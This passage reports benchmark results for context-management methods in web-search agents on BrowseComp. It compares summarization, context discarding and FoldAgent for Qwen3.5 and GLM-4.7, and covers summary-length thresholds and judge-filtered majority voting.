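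The middle columns of the table give Qwen3.5's results on BrowseComp, the hardest set, as percentages, along with the average number of tool calls. "Gave up or unsure" counts only failures. The last two columns give accuracy averaged over all three sets.

| Method | Correct | Gave up or unsure | No answer | Tool calls | Qwen3.5, all sets | GLM-4.7, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no management | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 54.4 | 51.8 |
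| summary by length | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| summary by turns | 46.6 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| summary when stuck | 45.8 | 4.6 | 37.0 | 53.4 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| discard all | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| keep latest | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| keep latest with summary | 48.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| FoldAgent | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 57.5 |

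Every method beat leaving the text unchanged, by 5 to 11 points on average, and at least roughly doubled the number of tool calls on BrowseComp. With summaries, the models almost stopped giving up, but they still left more than a third of the questions unanswered. Xia and colleagues recommend "keep latest with summary", which had the highest average over both models. It led FoldAgent by only 0.4 points, and FoldAgent was the best method for Qwen3.5 but the worst of the seven for GLM-4.7. As with K, choosing a method requires testing with the model in use.

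The rule of taking the cheapest setting that the test cannot tell apart from the best also applies here. Xia and colleagues varied the length at which Qwen3.5 summarizes its text on BrowseComp. These are averages and standard deviations over five runs:

| Summarize at | Correct | Gave up or unsure | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6 ± 0.9 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2 ± 5.2 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 50.6 |
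| 64,000 tokens | 45.0 ± 2.9 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 41.7 |

Accuracy peaks at a limit of 32,000 tokens, but the differences are within the variation between runs. The limit mainly changes how the agent fails. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the agent makes 28% fewer tool calls and is about as accurate, but its prompts are longer, so a designer would have to time both limits to see which is faster.

An agent can also run the same search several times. Xia and colleagues sampled eight attempts per question without managing the text, had a judge model discard those in which the agent gave up or sounded unsure, and took the most common remaining answer. Discarding these attempts raised the vote's average accuracy from 64.9% to 69.4% for Qwen3.5 and from 64.0% to 66.6% for GLM-4.7. The judge was not given the correct answers, so the method would work on questions whose answers are not already known, but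 it takes eight times as much searching.
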